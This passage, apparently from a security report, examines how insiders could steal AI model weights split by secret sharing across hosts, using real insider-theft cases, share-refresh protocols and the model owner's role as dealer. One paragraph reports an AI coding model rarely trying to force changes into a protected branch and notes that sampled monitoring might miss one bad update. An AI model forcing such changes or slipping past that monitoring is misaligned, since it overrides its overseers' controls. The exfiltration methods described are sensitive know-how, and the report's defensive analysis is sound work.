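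Krebs on Security (2019) reported that Thompson used methods that had been well understood for years, although many people had suspected that she kept some access from her old job. Capital One had misconfigured a firewall on its rented servers, and Thompson made the firewall pass a request to an internal Amazon service that issues temporary credentials. Capital One had also given the firewall too many permissions, so the credentials let her list and read the bank's stored files.

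Cancelling every account she had ever held at Amazon would therefore have made no difference. It is less clear how much her old job helped. Evan Johnson, a security manager at Cloudflare, told Krebs on Security that running services in Amazon's cloud takes a lot of specialised knowledge, and that people without it would not learn of this attack from the main configuration guides. Her experience as an S3 engineer probably gave her a head start, but an outsider could have learned the method too.

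A host can protect itself against what a former engineer remembers by fixing the weaknesses they know about. Amazon told a US senator that it would start scanning its customers' firewalls from the public internet, according to SecureWorld, presumably to catch the same mistake. A host can't list everything a former engineer remembers, so it has to assume they know the network layout, the unpatched machines and the alarms that nobody monitors. Some of this knowledge can also be used elsewhere, just as Thompson's one technique worked against 200 organisations. If all the hosts run the same MPC software, an engineer who finds a flaw at the first host may be able to exploit it at the others without working there.

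### A key that still worked

Sudhish Kasaba Ramesh resigned from Cisco in about April 2018. He had worked on automation and data access for a team whose servers, rented from Amazon, ran the company's Webex Teams meeting software. On 24 September 2018, he got back into the servers and ran code that deleted 456 virtual machines. The U.S. Department of Justice's *San Jose Man Sentenced To Two Years Imprisonment For Damaging Cisco’s Network* reports that this shut down more than 16,000 accounts for up to two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million in staff time on repairs and refunded over $1 million to customers. The judge sentenced Ramesh to two years in prison.

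Bradbury reports in *Former Cisco engineer gets 2-year prison sentence for Webex hack* that Ramesh used his Amazon access key, a long password that programs use to log in. Cisco evidently hadn't cancelled it. Keys are easy to miss because they are often stored in scripts, outside the staff directory where an administrator disables a leaver's main account. Opexus made a similar mistake over a shorter period when it left one of the Akhter brothers connected after firing him.

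Investigators caught Ramesh easily because he had launched the code from his work computer and used his own credit card to pay for the cloud account behind it. No customer data leaked. If he had held the same kind of key at a host of secret-shared weights, he could have copied a share instead.

This problem has the simplest remedy of the three. The host needs a list of every account, key and certificate each person can use, and has to cancel or replace all of them on that person's last day. It also has to replace shared passwords, including those for the management controllers.

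### A copy, and colleagues who stayed behind

Nickolas Sharp was a senior developer at a New York maker of wireless equipment and had credentials for the company's servers at Amazon. When he pleaded guilty, the U.S. Department of Justice said he had repeatedly misused his administrator access in about December 2020 to download gigabytes of data. He stayed with the company until about April 2021. Closing his accounts then could not undo the earlier downloads.

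Chen Li-ming left his job as an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, to join the marketing division of Tokyo Electron Taiwan, which supplies TSMC with manufacturing equipment. He still had friends at TSMC. 香港中通社's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026), a Hong Kong news agency's report, describes how from August 2023 he repeatedly asked two former colleagues to open internal documents on their work laptops so that he could photograph the screens with his phone. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, had no permission to use the database, so he borrowed the login of a colleague who didn't know what he was doing, photographed confidential data and sent it to Chen Li-ming. No published account describes Chen Li-ming taking files when he left or using an old login.

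According to Good Morning America, the judge found that Chen Li-ming mainly wanted to "improve his personal work performance". Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reports that TSMC noticed irregularities in an internal investigation and went to the authorities in July 2025, nearly two years after the requests began. Investigators also found TSMC material in Tokyo Electron Taiwan's cloud storage, so the copies had spread beyond the people who made them.

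Taiwan's Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July 2026, which made Chen Li-ming's ten-year sentence and Chen Wei-chieh's six-year sentence final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*. The two colleagues with the laptops got three and two years. The court also fined Tokyo Electron Taiwan NT$150 million, about $5 million, but suspended the fine on condition that the company pay the same amount to TSMC and the treasury. The company told Reuters it would not appeal (Lee 2026, *Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit says it will not appeal ruling*).

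Someone can copy a process recipe by photographing a screen, but not an 8-terabyte share. A former colleague could still plug in a disk as a favour to someone who has moved to another host. That colleague would already have a row in the owner's table, but the person who moved might have one only at the new host. Together they can reach two shares. The minimum insider set counts them as two people, although the second is much easier to recruit when the first is a friend.

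### The mobile adversary

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, a 1991 paper by Rafail Ostrovsky and Moti Yung, describes a network in which an adversary infects some of the computers in every round while the defenders detect infected ones at the same rate. Only a limited fraction of the computers is infected at any moment, but over time the adversary may have been in all of them. Cryptographers call this a mobile adversary. An employee who moves from one host to another is a slow version of it, working at only one host at a time but becoming familiar with each.

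Ordinary secret sharing offers no protection here. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, as Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, in *Proactive secret sharing*, pointed out, the adversary has to reach fewer than *k* locations during the secret's entire lifetime. Their answer was to renew the shares periodically without changing the secret, so that what the adversary learned in one period is of no use in the next. If *H<sub>t</sub>*(*a*) is the set of hosts whose shares adversary *a* obtains in period *t*, the non-collusion assumption relaxes from

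$$\Big|\bigcup_t H_t(a)\Big| \le k-1 \qquad \text{to} \qquad |H_t(a)| \le k-1 \ \text{ for each } t.$$

Renewing the shares can greatly reduce the risk that an attacker collects all of them. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of compromising each of three hosts in any given year and needs all three shares. Without renewal, the chance of compromising a particular host within ten years is 1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup>, or about 18%, and the chance of compromising all three is about 0.6%. If the hosts renew the shares every year and remove any intruder as they do so, the attacker has to compromise all three within the same year. The ten-year risk is then about 10 × 0.02<sup>3</sup>, or 0.008%, which is about 77 times lower.

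### Changing the shares without changing the weight

In the earlier example, three hosts held 17, 80 and 45, which add up to 42 modulo 100. To refresh these shares, the hosts add three random numbers that sum to 0 modulo 100, such as 30, 50 and 20. The new shares are 47, 30 (130 modulo 100) and 65. They add up to 142, so the weight is still 42.

Suppose a former employee of the first host copied its share, 17, before the refresh and later gets 30 and 65 from the other two hosts. The three numbers add up to 112, or 12 modulo 100. This is 30 too low because the first host added 30 to its share during the refresh. The former employee doesn't know how much was added, so every weight from 0 to 99 is still possible.

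Either the dealer or the hosts can choose the random numbers used to make new shares. In *Secret sharing scheme based on hashing*, a 2023 proposal, the dealer periodically issues new shares. For model weights, the owner would have to keep returning to the complete model to do this. The hosts can instead update the shares themselves. With three hosts, each draws three random numbers that sum to zero, keeps one and sends one to each of the other two. Each host then adds the number it kept and the two it received to its share.

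| | For host 1 | For host 2 | For host 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn by host 1 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 100 |
| Drawn by host 2 | 5 | 15 | 80 | 100 |
| Drawn by host 3 | 15 | 75 | 10 | 100 |
| Added to the share, modulo 100 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 100 |

*FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) uses the same three steps to protect digital signature keys. *Pivot* (2026), which protects a different kind of key, explains that involving every host helps because one honest contribution makes the result unpredictable, even if the other hosts choose their numbers badly or deliberately.

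Shamir's scheme works in much the same way, except that the hosts add a random polynomial whose constant term is zero. With the earlier line 42 + 17*x* modulo 101, adding 25*x* changes the shares from 59, 76 and 93 to 84, 25 and 67. The first two new shares still recover the secret, since 2 × 84 − 25 = 143, which is 42 modulo 101.

### What a refresh requires

The hosts have to erase the old shares, because a thief who later finds a complete old set can rebuild the weights from it. In *Pivot*, honest servers also delete the zero-shares they received and any temporary data from the refresh, since someone with those could convert a new share back into an old one. Erasing terabytes reliably is hard because solid-state drives keep spare blocks that ordinary deletion may not touch. It is safer to encrypt each period's share under a new key and destroy the key afterwards.

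Backups cause the same trouble, because if all three hosts keep their January backups, a thief can collect them in March, June and October and have a matching set. But an owner who worries that a shared administrator might delete shares has good reason to want backups. Under replicated sharing, a host that loses its data can get it back from the other two. Otherwise, the hosts can delete each backup when they refresh, or the owner can keep a separate copy of the model offline.

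All the hosts also have to switch to their new shares at the same point, because calculations that mix old and new shares produce nonsense, like the 12 above. A cautious host keeps its old share until the others confirm that their new ones are ready. An attacker who can delay the last confirmation gets more time to collect the old shares.

A dishonest host could use the refresh to sabotage the model. If its three numbers added up to 107 instead of 100, the weight would change from 42 to 49 unnoticed, and doing this to every weight would ruin the model without revealing it. Protocols therefore include checks, and some need most of the hosts to be honest so that they can agree on whose numbers to accept. *Brief Announcement* (Dolev, ElDefrawy and colleagues, 2016) proposes a way to do without an honest majority.

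A refresh doesn't remove anyone who still has access to a host. If Ramesh's key had opened a server with a share on it, he could have come back after each refresh for the new share. The hosts need to replace credentials and reinstall software on the same schedule as the refreshes. Baron, El Defrawy and colleagues point out in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks, Revisited* that Ostrovsky and Yung's model also assumes that the adversary can't predict or reconstruct the random numbers a host uses while it is clean. An engineer who tampered with the random-number generator before leaving would break that assumption.

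### The cost for terabytes

Published schemes often refresh something small, such as a signing key. To refresh a model with a trillion weights, each of three hosts would have to send 8 terabytes of random numbers to each of the other two. Sending those 16 terabytes takes a host about three and a half hours over a 10-gigabit connection, or 21 minutes at 100 gigabits.

The hosts can avoid nearly all of this traffic if each pair agrees on a short secret key, which both hosts expand into the same long stream of random-looking numbers. One host adds the stream to its share and the other subtracts it, so the total, and therefore the weights, stay the same. Security then depends on the generator that expands the keys, and the hosts have to erase the keys afterwards along with the old shares.

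The remaining work is to read 8 terabytes, change every number and write the result. A single drive that reads and writes 5 gigabytes a second would take about 53 minutes, while 20 servers working on separate parts would need less than three minutes. Replicated sharing doubles these times. A host that keeps the old share until the switch also needs room for both versions. A nightly refresh looks feasible on these figures, but nobody seems to have published a test of one on a frontier-sized model. An MPC system that prepares data in advance for particular shares might also have to redo some of that preparation.

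The timing of a refresh matters more than the resources it uses. If the hosts refresh every Wednesday, a technician could copy one share on Friday, their last day at one host, and another on Monday at their new host. Both shares would come from the same period, so they would be enough to reconstruct the weights in a 2-of-3 scheme. An extra refresh whenever someone with access leaves would prevent this. If each of three hosts has 20 people with access and 15% of them leave every year, that adds nine refreshes a year.

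### Two jobs in one period

Refreshing the shares protects against people who gain access to the hosts one after another. It does little against R. Moss, who works at two hosts in the same week, or someone who secretly holds a second job at another host, because either could copy both shares between refreshes.

Refreshing the shares more often makes theft harder but not impossible. Copying 8 terabytes to a hard disk at 200 megabytes a second takes about 11 hours, so if the hosts refresh every hour, a thief can't copy a whole share before it changes. But the hosts share each weight separately, so in a 2-of-3 scheme, matching fragments of two shares reveal the weights they cover. A thief could copy the first twentieth of both shares in one period and the second twentieth in the next, and have the whole model after 20 periods, because the weights themselves never change. The thief would have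 to coordinate the two copies and keep coming back, which gives the hosts more chances to notice.

An engineer who remembers a security flaw at one host can exploit it after moving to a second host, and take the current share from both. Refreshing the shares doesn't prevent this, because it only makes old copies useless.

### Cooling-off periods and non-compete clauses

The owner could try to prevent staff from moving between hosts, or at least delay them. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a rival for some time after leaving. During a paid cooling-off period, often called garden leave, the employer pays the person to stay at home before they start their next job.

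Whether a non-compete clause can be enforced depends largely on where the employee works. California, where many AI and cloud companies are based, voids nearly all such clauses. The US Federal Trade Commission adopted a national ban in 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside before it took effect, and the agency dropped its appeal in 2025. German law permits a clause of up to two years if the employer pays at least half the person's former pay during that time. The hosts can't get around these limits by agreeing not to hire each other's staff, because such an agreement could itself break competition law.

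If the waiting period is unpaid, workers bear most of the cost. A technician on $60,000 a year who has to stay out of the trade for six months loses $30,000. Workers may also earn less while still employed, since an employer has little reason to give a raise to someone who can't easily leave. Paying nine leavers a year to wait six months each would cost the owner $270,000 a year, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. An unpaid ban might even make theft more likely if a person with recent knowledge of a host ends up short of money and angry at the company.

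Neither measure would have helped much in the cases above. Thompson waited more than two years and Ramesh about five months, and neither needed a job at a rival to break in. Chen Li-ming went to a supplier, a move that an ordinary non-compete clause might not cover.

A narrower rule would work better for copied shares. Each host could keep new staff away from the machines that hold its share until the first refresh after their start date. By the time they get access, any share they copied at their last employer would be out of date. With a nightly refresh they would wait a day, nobody would lose pay, and the hosts wouldn't need to know who the other hosts are. The rule fails only if the new employee still works for the old employer or can still get into its systems.

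## Contractor administrators who crossed compartments in intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies divide their secrets so that one disloyal person can reach only a few of them. Several IT contractors have got around those divisions, and the official accounts of how they did it are unusually detailed.

### Clearances, need to know and compartments

Before someone may read classified documents, investigators check their background and an agency grants them a security clearance, which sets how sensitive the material they see can be. The highest ordinary level, Top Secret, covers information whose release could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The reader must also need the document for their job, a rule known as need to know. For the most sensitive material, officials approve people one compartment at a time. Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI) mostly protects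 intelligence sources and methods, and special access programmes protect projects such as secret weapons. Approval for one compartment doesn't let an analyst open another, even with a Top Secret clearance.

Unlike a single secret share, a single compartment is valuable to a thief, because the documents in it are readable.

System administrators don't fit well into compartments. A backup program has to read every file it copies, so whoever runs it can usually read them too. Moving an office to new servers means copying its files in bulk. The administrator who manages accounts decides in practice who can open which folder, because a computer enforces need to know only through a list of permissions that somebody has to maintain. An agency can encrypt files with keys that its administrators don't hold, but this makes the files harder to search and to recover after a fault.

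### How Edward Snowden got his access

Edward Snowden worked for BAE Systems as an administrator on a CIA contract, then took an entry-level IT job at the CIA itself in August 2006. In 2009 he moved to Perot Systems, which Dell bought that year, and spent much of the next four years as an administrator on National Security Agency (NSA) contracts. According to a footnote in the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), Dell was a subcontractor to CACI on the NSA's field IT support contracts. From March 2013 Snowden was an NSA analyst employed by Booz Allen Hamilton.

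The shared clearance system made these moves quick. Perot sponsored Snowden on 25 March 2009, the NSA looked him up in a database that all the intelligence agencies use, and it approved him on 7 April. The NSA's check came about three weeks before a new entry appeared in his record. The public version of the review redacts the entry's contents, but it was serious enough for the CIA to refuse him access to its information in 2010, when Dell tried to move him to a CIA job. A routine reinvestigation in 2011 found nothing against him, partly because the investigators never spoke to his CIA supervisors. In early 2012 he became an administrator at the NSA's site in Hawaii.

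According to the House Intelligence Committee, he began mass downloads on 12 July 2012. He used two ordinary programs, wget and DownThemAll, which the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators. He gave them lists of web addresses, sometimes generated by a short script, and they copied every page. He then used his administrator rights to search other employees' personal network drives. The committee also found that he asked several colleagues for their login details to reach information his own account couldn't.

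Snowden's job included moving large numbers of files between servers, so his copying didn't set off any alerts for abnormal traffic. A fellow administrator noticed how full his personal drive was and asked about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his duties. Logging has this weakness wherever an administrator's normal work looks like theft, as it would at a host that moves shares between servers every week.

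The analyst job gave him access to more documents, but his new desk lacked the type of workstation he had used to get files out. So he drove 20 minutes to his old building after hours and used his old desk, though his new job gave him no reason to be there. Evidently nobody had ended his access when he changed employers.

The committee says he removed about 1.5 million documents in all. They came from the NSA's internal network and from JWICS, a Top Secret network that the intelligence agencies share. Through JWICS, he copied other agencies' classified web pages from his desk in Hawaii without having to work as an administrator at those agencies.

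### What remains disputed

Snowden has said that he reported his concerns to more than ten officials, and that misleading testimony to Congress in March 2013 was his "breaking point". The committee found no evidence that he reported them and pointed out that the downloads began eight months before the testimony. He also insists that he hasn't shared the full set of documents with anyone. The committee counters by quoting a Russian member of parliament who said in 2016 that Snowden "did share intelligence" with Moscow, but this is weak evidence by itself.

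The committee is not a neutral source. It did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, to avoid disturbing a possible trial, and relied instead on officials who had read reports of interviews with the co-workers. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, published a rebuttal that called the committee's public summary "aggressively dishonest" and one-sided. The full review, which the House Intelligence Committee released with redactions three months later, partly supports that complaint. Its summary states as fact that Snowden never got a high-school equivalency diploma, but a footnote notes that one of his associates claims to have seen official records of it.

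The account of how Snowden copied the files is probably more reliable than the account of his character, because the NSA reconstructed his methods from forensic evidence. The exception is the claim that he used colleagues' logins, since he said publicly in January 2014 that he had never stolen passwords or tricked his co-workers. Even without the logins, he would have had the bulk downloads and the personal drives.

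### Harold Martin's seven employers

Snowden took his documents in less than a year, mostly through one workplace, while Harold Martin's thefts continued for nearly 20 years as he changed jobs. Between December 1993 and August 2016, at least seven private companies employed him and assigned him to several government agencies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*. He needed a clearance at every agency, and at various times was cleared for Top Secret and SCI material.

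From the late 1990s, Martin took classified documents from secure locations and computer systems. He kept them on paper and in digital form at his home and in his car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Federal Charge of Willful Retention*. His indictment listed documents from the NSA, US Cyber Command, the CIA and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. He pleaded guilty to keeping the material, and in July 2019 a judge sentenced him to nine years in prison. No court found that he had passed any of it on.

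Martin is the closest parallel to an insider who collects shares by moving between hosts. Each agency could have found his clearance in order, but none could see what he had brought home from the others. Unlike an old document, which can stay useful for decades, an old share is useless after a refresh. The government told the court that after a theft like his, it often has to treat the material as compromised and may have to change or abandon whole programmes.

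### What the NSA changed, and what auditors found

In June 2013 the NSA began 40 measures it called Secure-the-Net. Congress later ordered the agency to require two people for the work of its most powerful administrators. The House committee thought the NSA could have stopped Snowden, or greatly reduced what he took, with fairly simple steps such as disabling USB ports on most workstations and requiring a second person for any transfer to removable media.

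The Department of Defense Inspector General audited the programme in 2016. Government Executive (2017) reported on the redacted audit report after its release under the Freedom of Information Act. The auditors chose the seven measures they thought mattered most for controlling privileged users, who have more access than ordinary work requires.

| Measure | Finding in August 2016 |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different rights | Implemented |
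| Count the administrators | Implemented |
| Require two people to enter data centres and machine rooms | Partly implemented; racks unlocked at three of four sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly implemented; some high-risk users not covered |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not effectively implemented |
| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not achieved |
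| Reduce the number of people allowed to use removable media for transfers | Not achieved |

The unlocked racks were in Texas, at the Utah Data Center and at a laboratory at North Carolina State University. The auditors didn't choose the four sites as a statistical sample, so finding unlocked racks at three of them doesn't give an estimate for the whole agency. It does show how the rule can fail in practice, because one technician can reach the hardware in an unlocked rack whenever the other isn't paying attention.

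Before the leaks, the NSA did not know how many privileged users it had. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet, which it no longer had by the time of the audit. In 2013 it withdrew privileged access from some users and made them reapply. It then treated the resulting total as a reduction, although it couldn't document the earlier number, and the total kept rising until at least May 2016. The NSA also had no reliable earlier count of the people allowed to move data on removable media, because their list had become corrupted in the months before the leaks. It compared the new applications with an unsupported estimate and declared the measure complete, but the number of people with this permission rose over the next year.

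The actual totals are secret, but they affect the risk of theft. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 people have such access and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing data in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 9.5%. With 100 people, it is about 1%. One person is enough in both cases, so the minimum insider set stays at one. Requiring a second person for every sensitive action raises it to two, if nobody can get around the requirement.

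The NSA accepted all the recommendations in principle, though the auditors found some of its replies incomplete. It called its progress "a good news story" and said it had acted quickly because the risk was urgent. Urgency is a reasonable defence of the first few months, but it is less convincing for 2015, when the agency reported 34 of the 40 measures complete although it had only partly implemented some of those. The agency's own inspector general reported in 2018 that it still hadn't properly implemented two-person access to data centres and equipment rooms.

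Like the NSA, the CIA was behind schedule. An August 2016 report by its inspector general, cited by the House committee, found that the agency had not yet introduced multi-factor authentication, such as a physical token, even for privileged users of its main systems.

An owner of model weights should therefore ask a host for evidence that a control works, such as its current list of administrators and the previous year's list. Without the earlier list, the host can't show that the number of administrators has fallen.

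### Cases up to 2026

Abraham Lemma had worked as an IT contractor at the National Reconnaissance Office, the State Department and the Justice Department. On 3 November 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiring to pass defence secrets to Ethiopia. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former U.S. Government Contractor Pleads Guilty to Spying for Ethiopia* (2026) reports that he used his administrator access to remove Top Secret information from a secure facility. Between 2021 and his arrest in August 2023, he and senior Ethiopian officials conspired to transmit dozens of classified items. ABC News' *US contractor admits passing US top-secret information to Ethiopia* (2026) reports that Ethiopian officials used the intelligence in military operations. Lemma agreed to a sentence of between 10 years and 21 years 10 months. His case again shows that one contractor can hold technical posts at several agencies,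 though working at three doesn't mean that he stole from all of them.

Two other contractors face charges. Prosecutors accuse Aurelio Perez-Lugones, an IT specialist on intelligence contracts, of printing or copying classified reports between October 2025 and January 2026 and giving the information to a reporter. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Man Indicted on Unlawful Transmission and Retention* quotes a message in which he allegedly told the reporter he was "going quiet for a bit" to see whether anyone asked questions. According to the trade publication ClearanceJobs, his employer had noticed the activity. If the charges are true, the company caught him within about three months, much sooner than Martin was caught, but the reporter had already used his information in at least five articles.

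In October 2026 the FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a systems-integration developer for a CIA contractor, on a charge of leaking secrets to a partner who published them. An official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026) alleged that Brinksman had "reached far outside his own duties" to get the secrets.

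Monitoring also depends on trustworthy staff. Nathan Laatsch, an IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to passing defence secrets to a foreign government (Cullum, 2026, *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*). He was a government employee, so stricter screening of contractors would not have stopped him.

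Richeline Fung's case involved fraud, but it may be the most relevant to undisclosed overlap between hosts. She secretly held contractor jobs tied to six agencies while working full time for the US government's cyber-defence agency, and claimed up to 33 hours of work in a single day (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Former CISA employee pleads guilty to defrauding government with secret contractor jobs*). Anyone who added up all her timesheets would have noticed. Rival hosts don't exchange timesheets, so they would find a technician's second job even harder to spot.

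### How far the comparison with weight hosts goes

These cases exaggerate the danger to split weights in one respect, because the agencies were never as separate as rival companies are. The agencies belong to one government, accept each other's clearances, hire from the same pool of contractors and share a network, JWICS. Competing hosts have no equivalent network, so an administrator like Snowden at one of them would probably get only one share, unless he also worked for a supplier to the others.

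The Snowden and Martin cases probably understate the risk at commercial hosts, most of which vet their staff much less. Snowden had background investigations and polygraph tests, and Martin held clearances over many years. This vetting didn't stop either man, but it may well have kept out other people whom a commercial host would have hired. Opexus's check on the Akhter brothers shows how much commercial screening can miss. These cases don't show how often shared administrators steal, because the public learns only about those who are caught.

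Hosts can also lose some of their natural separation if they connect their servers to a common management network to make joint MPC easier to run. An administrator at one host may then be able to reach the machines at the others, much as Snowden reached other agencies' pages from Hawaii. The link between the hosts should therefore carry only the messages the protocol needs, and administration should use separate networks and accounts.

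## The model owner, which sees every share

The model owner's staff can reach every share without the second job, supplier's badge or shared network that an administrator at one host needs to reach another host's share. The owner has the complete model before any host receives a share, makes all the shares itself and usually writes the software the hosts run. Cryptographers call the party that splits a secret the dealer. Simple descriptions of secret sharing assume that the dealer is honest and has no further role after the split, but an AI company stays involved because it keeps changing the model.

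### From training to debugging

During training, the weights are unencrypted. The owner spreads a large model over thousands of chips, each with a slice of the weights in ordinary memory, so anyone who administers the whole cluster can read the whole model. The training software also saves the model regularly so that a crash doesn't waste weeks of work. A 90-day run with a save every three hours would produce 720 of these checkpoints. The owner may delete most of them, but each of the last few is nearly as good as the finished model. Researchers then make more copies for testing and fine-tuning.

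A program splits the result by reading the final checkpoint, drawing random numbers and writing out the shares. Whoever controls that program sees all of these. A less obvious theft is to keep the short seed from which computers usually generate random numbers, because anyone with the seed can recompute them. In the example with shares of 17, 80 and 45, the first two numbers came from the generator, so a thief with the seed needs only the third host's share to get 42. The hosts can make the seed useless by refreshing the shares among themselves soon after delivery, since the new shares include random numbers that the owner never drew.

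Sending all the shares from one server exposes them again, unless the owner has already encrypted each share so that only its host can decrypt it.

After that, the owner's access depends mostly on the software. An engineer who can add a few lines to the code on every host can make each one send out its share. Debugging can also expose the weights. When the shared model gives a wrong answer, engineers can find the fault fastest by comparing each layer with an ordinary copy of the model, so they will want to keep one. They could instead ask the hosts to reveal intermediate results, but these can reveal the weights too. If a layer multiplies an input of 10,000 numbers by a matrix of weights, 10,000 independent inputs and their outputs are enough to calculate the whole matrix.

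The table shows what some of the owner's staff can normally reach at each stage.

| Stage | Complete weights | All the shares | Code on every host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and checkpoints | Yes | Not yet made | No |
| Splitting | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delivery | No | Yes, unless encrypted for each host | No |
| New version of the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software update | Through the code | Through the code | Yes |
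| Debugging | Yes, with a reference copy | Sometimes | Often |

### When the owner administers every server

Renting servers from three cloud companies separates those companies' employees from one another, but the customer still has access to every share. *Reflections on trusting distributed trust* (Dauterman, Fang and colleagues, 2022) describes a developer whose app backs up users' secret keys by splitting each key between virtual machines at different clouds. The developer administers all of those machines, so an attacker who steals the developer's credentials can recover every key. An attacker could recover model weights in the same way by stealing the credentials of an owner who logs in to all the hosts as administrator.

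Their remedy lets outsiders check what each server is running. The developer can run one server without special hardware, and the others use secure hardware, ideally of different types so that one flaw doesn't expose them all. The developer seals a small framework that never changes, and its own public key, into each secure machine. To update the application, the developer signs the new code and sends it in. The framework checks the signature, sends users a hash of the code (a short fingerprint) and only then runs the code, in a sandbox that keeps it from interfering with the framework. Each machine also keeps these hashes in a log that nobody can alter. Anyone can check that all the servers report the same hash and that it matches the source code, which the developer publishes.

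In one prototype, producing one server's part of a digital signature took 15.8 milliseconds instead of 10.2, mostly because of the sandbox. The delay seems tolerable, but the secure environment had only 4 gigabytes of memory, and a share of a trillion-weight model takes up 8 terabytes.

The remedy also depends on attestation, which memory attacks such as TEE.fail can undermine, and it guarantees only that users can detect wrong code. Detection helps an owner of weights less than it helps the users of a backup service, who can stop trusting the service before they store anything more. A host with a 10-gigabit connection could send out its whole share in under two hours, perhaps before anyone had read the log. The owner could fix this by making every update wait in the log for a day or two before it first runs.

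Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is weak if the developer is the attacker and can push updates, because the published code can contain a backdoor that "could be very challenging to detect". For highly sensitive applications, they suggest that developers consider giving up the ability to push updates. That would also leave security flaws unfixed, a problem they found among companies that guard cryptocurrency keys. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) accepts a similar trade-off for unsplit models. It recommends sites with fixed software and restricted physical access for uses like national security and emergency response.

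A less drastic option is to keep updates but divide the power to approve them. RAND recommended in 2024 that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, with no means of bypassing the rule, such as a command that forces a change through. For shared weights, the framework could also require a signature from each host, given after the host's own engineers had read the code. A rogue employee of the owner would then need to deceive or recruit someone outside the company.

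The rule has to cover AI agents too, since they now write much of this code. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 very rarely did things like trying to force changes into the main branch of a code repository. For over 90% of employees, the company ran an automated supervisor on at least 10% of the model's code edits and commands. Checking that share should reveal repeated misbehavior, but it could easily miss a single bad update to the hosts' software.

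### Handing a server to another organisation

Dauterman and colleagues think the separation is better if the developer lets other organisations administer the servers. Several projects have done this with Prio, a system for collecting statistics privately. Each user's device splits its report into two shares and sends one to each of two servers. Each server adds up its shares, and only the two totals together reveal the result.

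Mozilla ran one of the two servers for Firefox's usage statistics, and the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG), the non-profit behind the free certificate service Let's Encrypt, ran the other. For statistics on Covid-19 exposure notifications from iPhones and Android phones, ISRG ran one server and the US National Institutes of Health ran the other. ISRG then launched Divvi Up, a service in which it runs the second server for other organisations.

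The split made ordinary engineering harder, because ISRG and its partners had to debug and test the system across organisations with no common release process or deployment system. Meta had similar trouble with a system that measures the effect of advertising through MPC between Meta and each advertiser. At first, adding an advertiser took months. An owner of model weights should expect at least as much work, because the hosts' software is more complicated and changes with the model.

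An organisation can serve many customers without creating a dangerous overlap. ISRG holds one share in each Prio system, so a break-in there reveals nothing unless the attacker also reaches the other server. Dauterman and colleagues contrast this with Blockdaemon, which runs servers for blockchain networks. It can run many servers in the same network, so compromising it could give an attacker a significant fraction of that network's servers.

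Prio also avoids the dealer problem, because each phone is the dealer for its own small report and no single dealer ever has all the data. This approach can't work for model weights. Giving ISRG a share of a model would keep the owner's administrators away from that share, but the owner would still have the original weights.

Two later systems have the same limitation when applied to weights. Flock, which Kaviani, Tan and colleagues presented in 2024, has each user's own software set up the servers, so the developer never controls them and needs no business deals with outside organisations. This works because the secret belongs to the user. Model weights are the developer's own secret, so the same arrangement would put the developer back in control of every server.

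The messaging service Signal comes closer to what Dauterman and colleagues proposed. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes its key-recovery system, which splits trust between secure hardware from Intel, AMD and Amazon at three cloud companies and costs about a quarter of a cent per user per year. Even an attacker with Signal's own credentials would have to defeat all three kinds of hardware. But the keys are tiny and originate on users' phones, unlike an AI company's weights, which originate on its own servers.

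### Whether the dealer can forget the weights

An owner can at least limit the splitting to a few people. RAND recommends that several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, approve every full copy of the weights. For work that needs unrestricted access, it suggests a room with no network connection, where nobody can bring in or take out storage devices. The owner could split the weights there, much like in a key ceremony, making an exception only for disks with encrypted shares. It could also have each training server split its own slice of the model whenever it saves a checkpoint. No disk would then hold the full weights, but the cluster's administrators could still read them from memory.

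If the model owner deletes the original weights after splitting them into shares, it still has every other checkpoint and fine-tuned version. It also has the copies that serve customers, since a frontier model would probably be far too slow under MPC. If the owner deleted all of these too, it would depend on the hosts to preserve the model. Suppose each host independently has a 1% chance of losing its share in a given year. The owner's chance of losing the model that year is then about 3% in a 3-of-3 scheme and 0.03% in a 2-of-3 scheme. Nobody outside the company can confirm that it deleted everything.

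Verifiable secret sharing doesn't confirm this either, despite its name. It lets the hosts check that their shares are consistent. In Paul Feldman's scheme of 1987, the dealer publishes a fingerprint of each coefficient of the polynomial. For the earlier line 42 + 17*x* modulo 101, the fingerprints could be

$$64^{42} = 339 \quad\text{and}\quad 64^{17} = 420 \pmod{607}.$$

Powers of 64 modulo 607 repeat every 101 steps, so their exponents follow arithmetic modulo 101. The first host, whose share is 59, calculates that 64<sup>59</sup> is 342 modulo 607 and confirms that 339 × 420 is too. The results match because 42 + 17 = 59, and a wrong share would fail the test.

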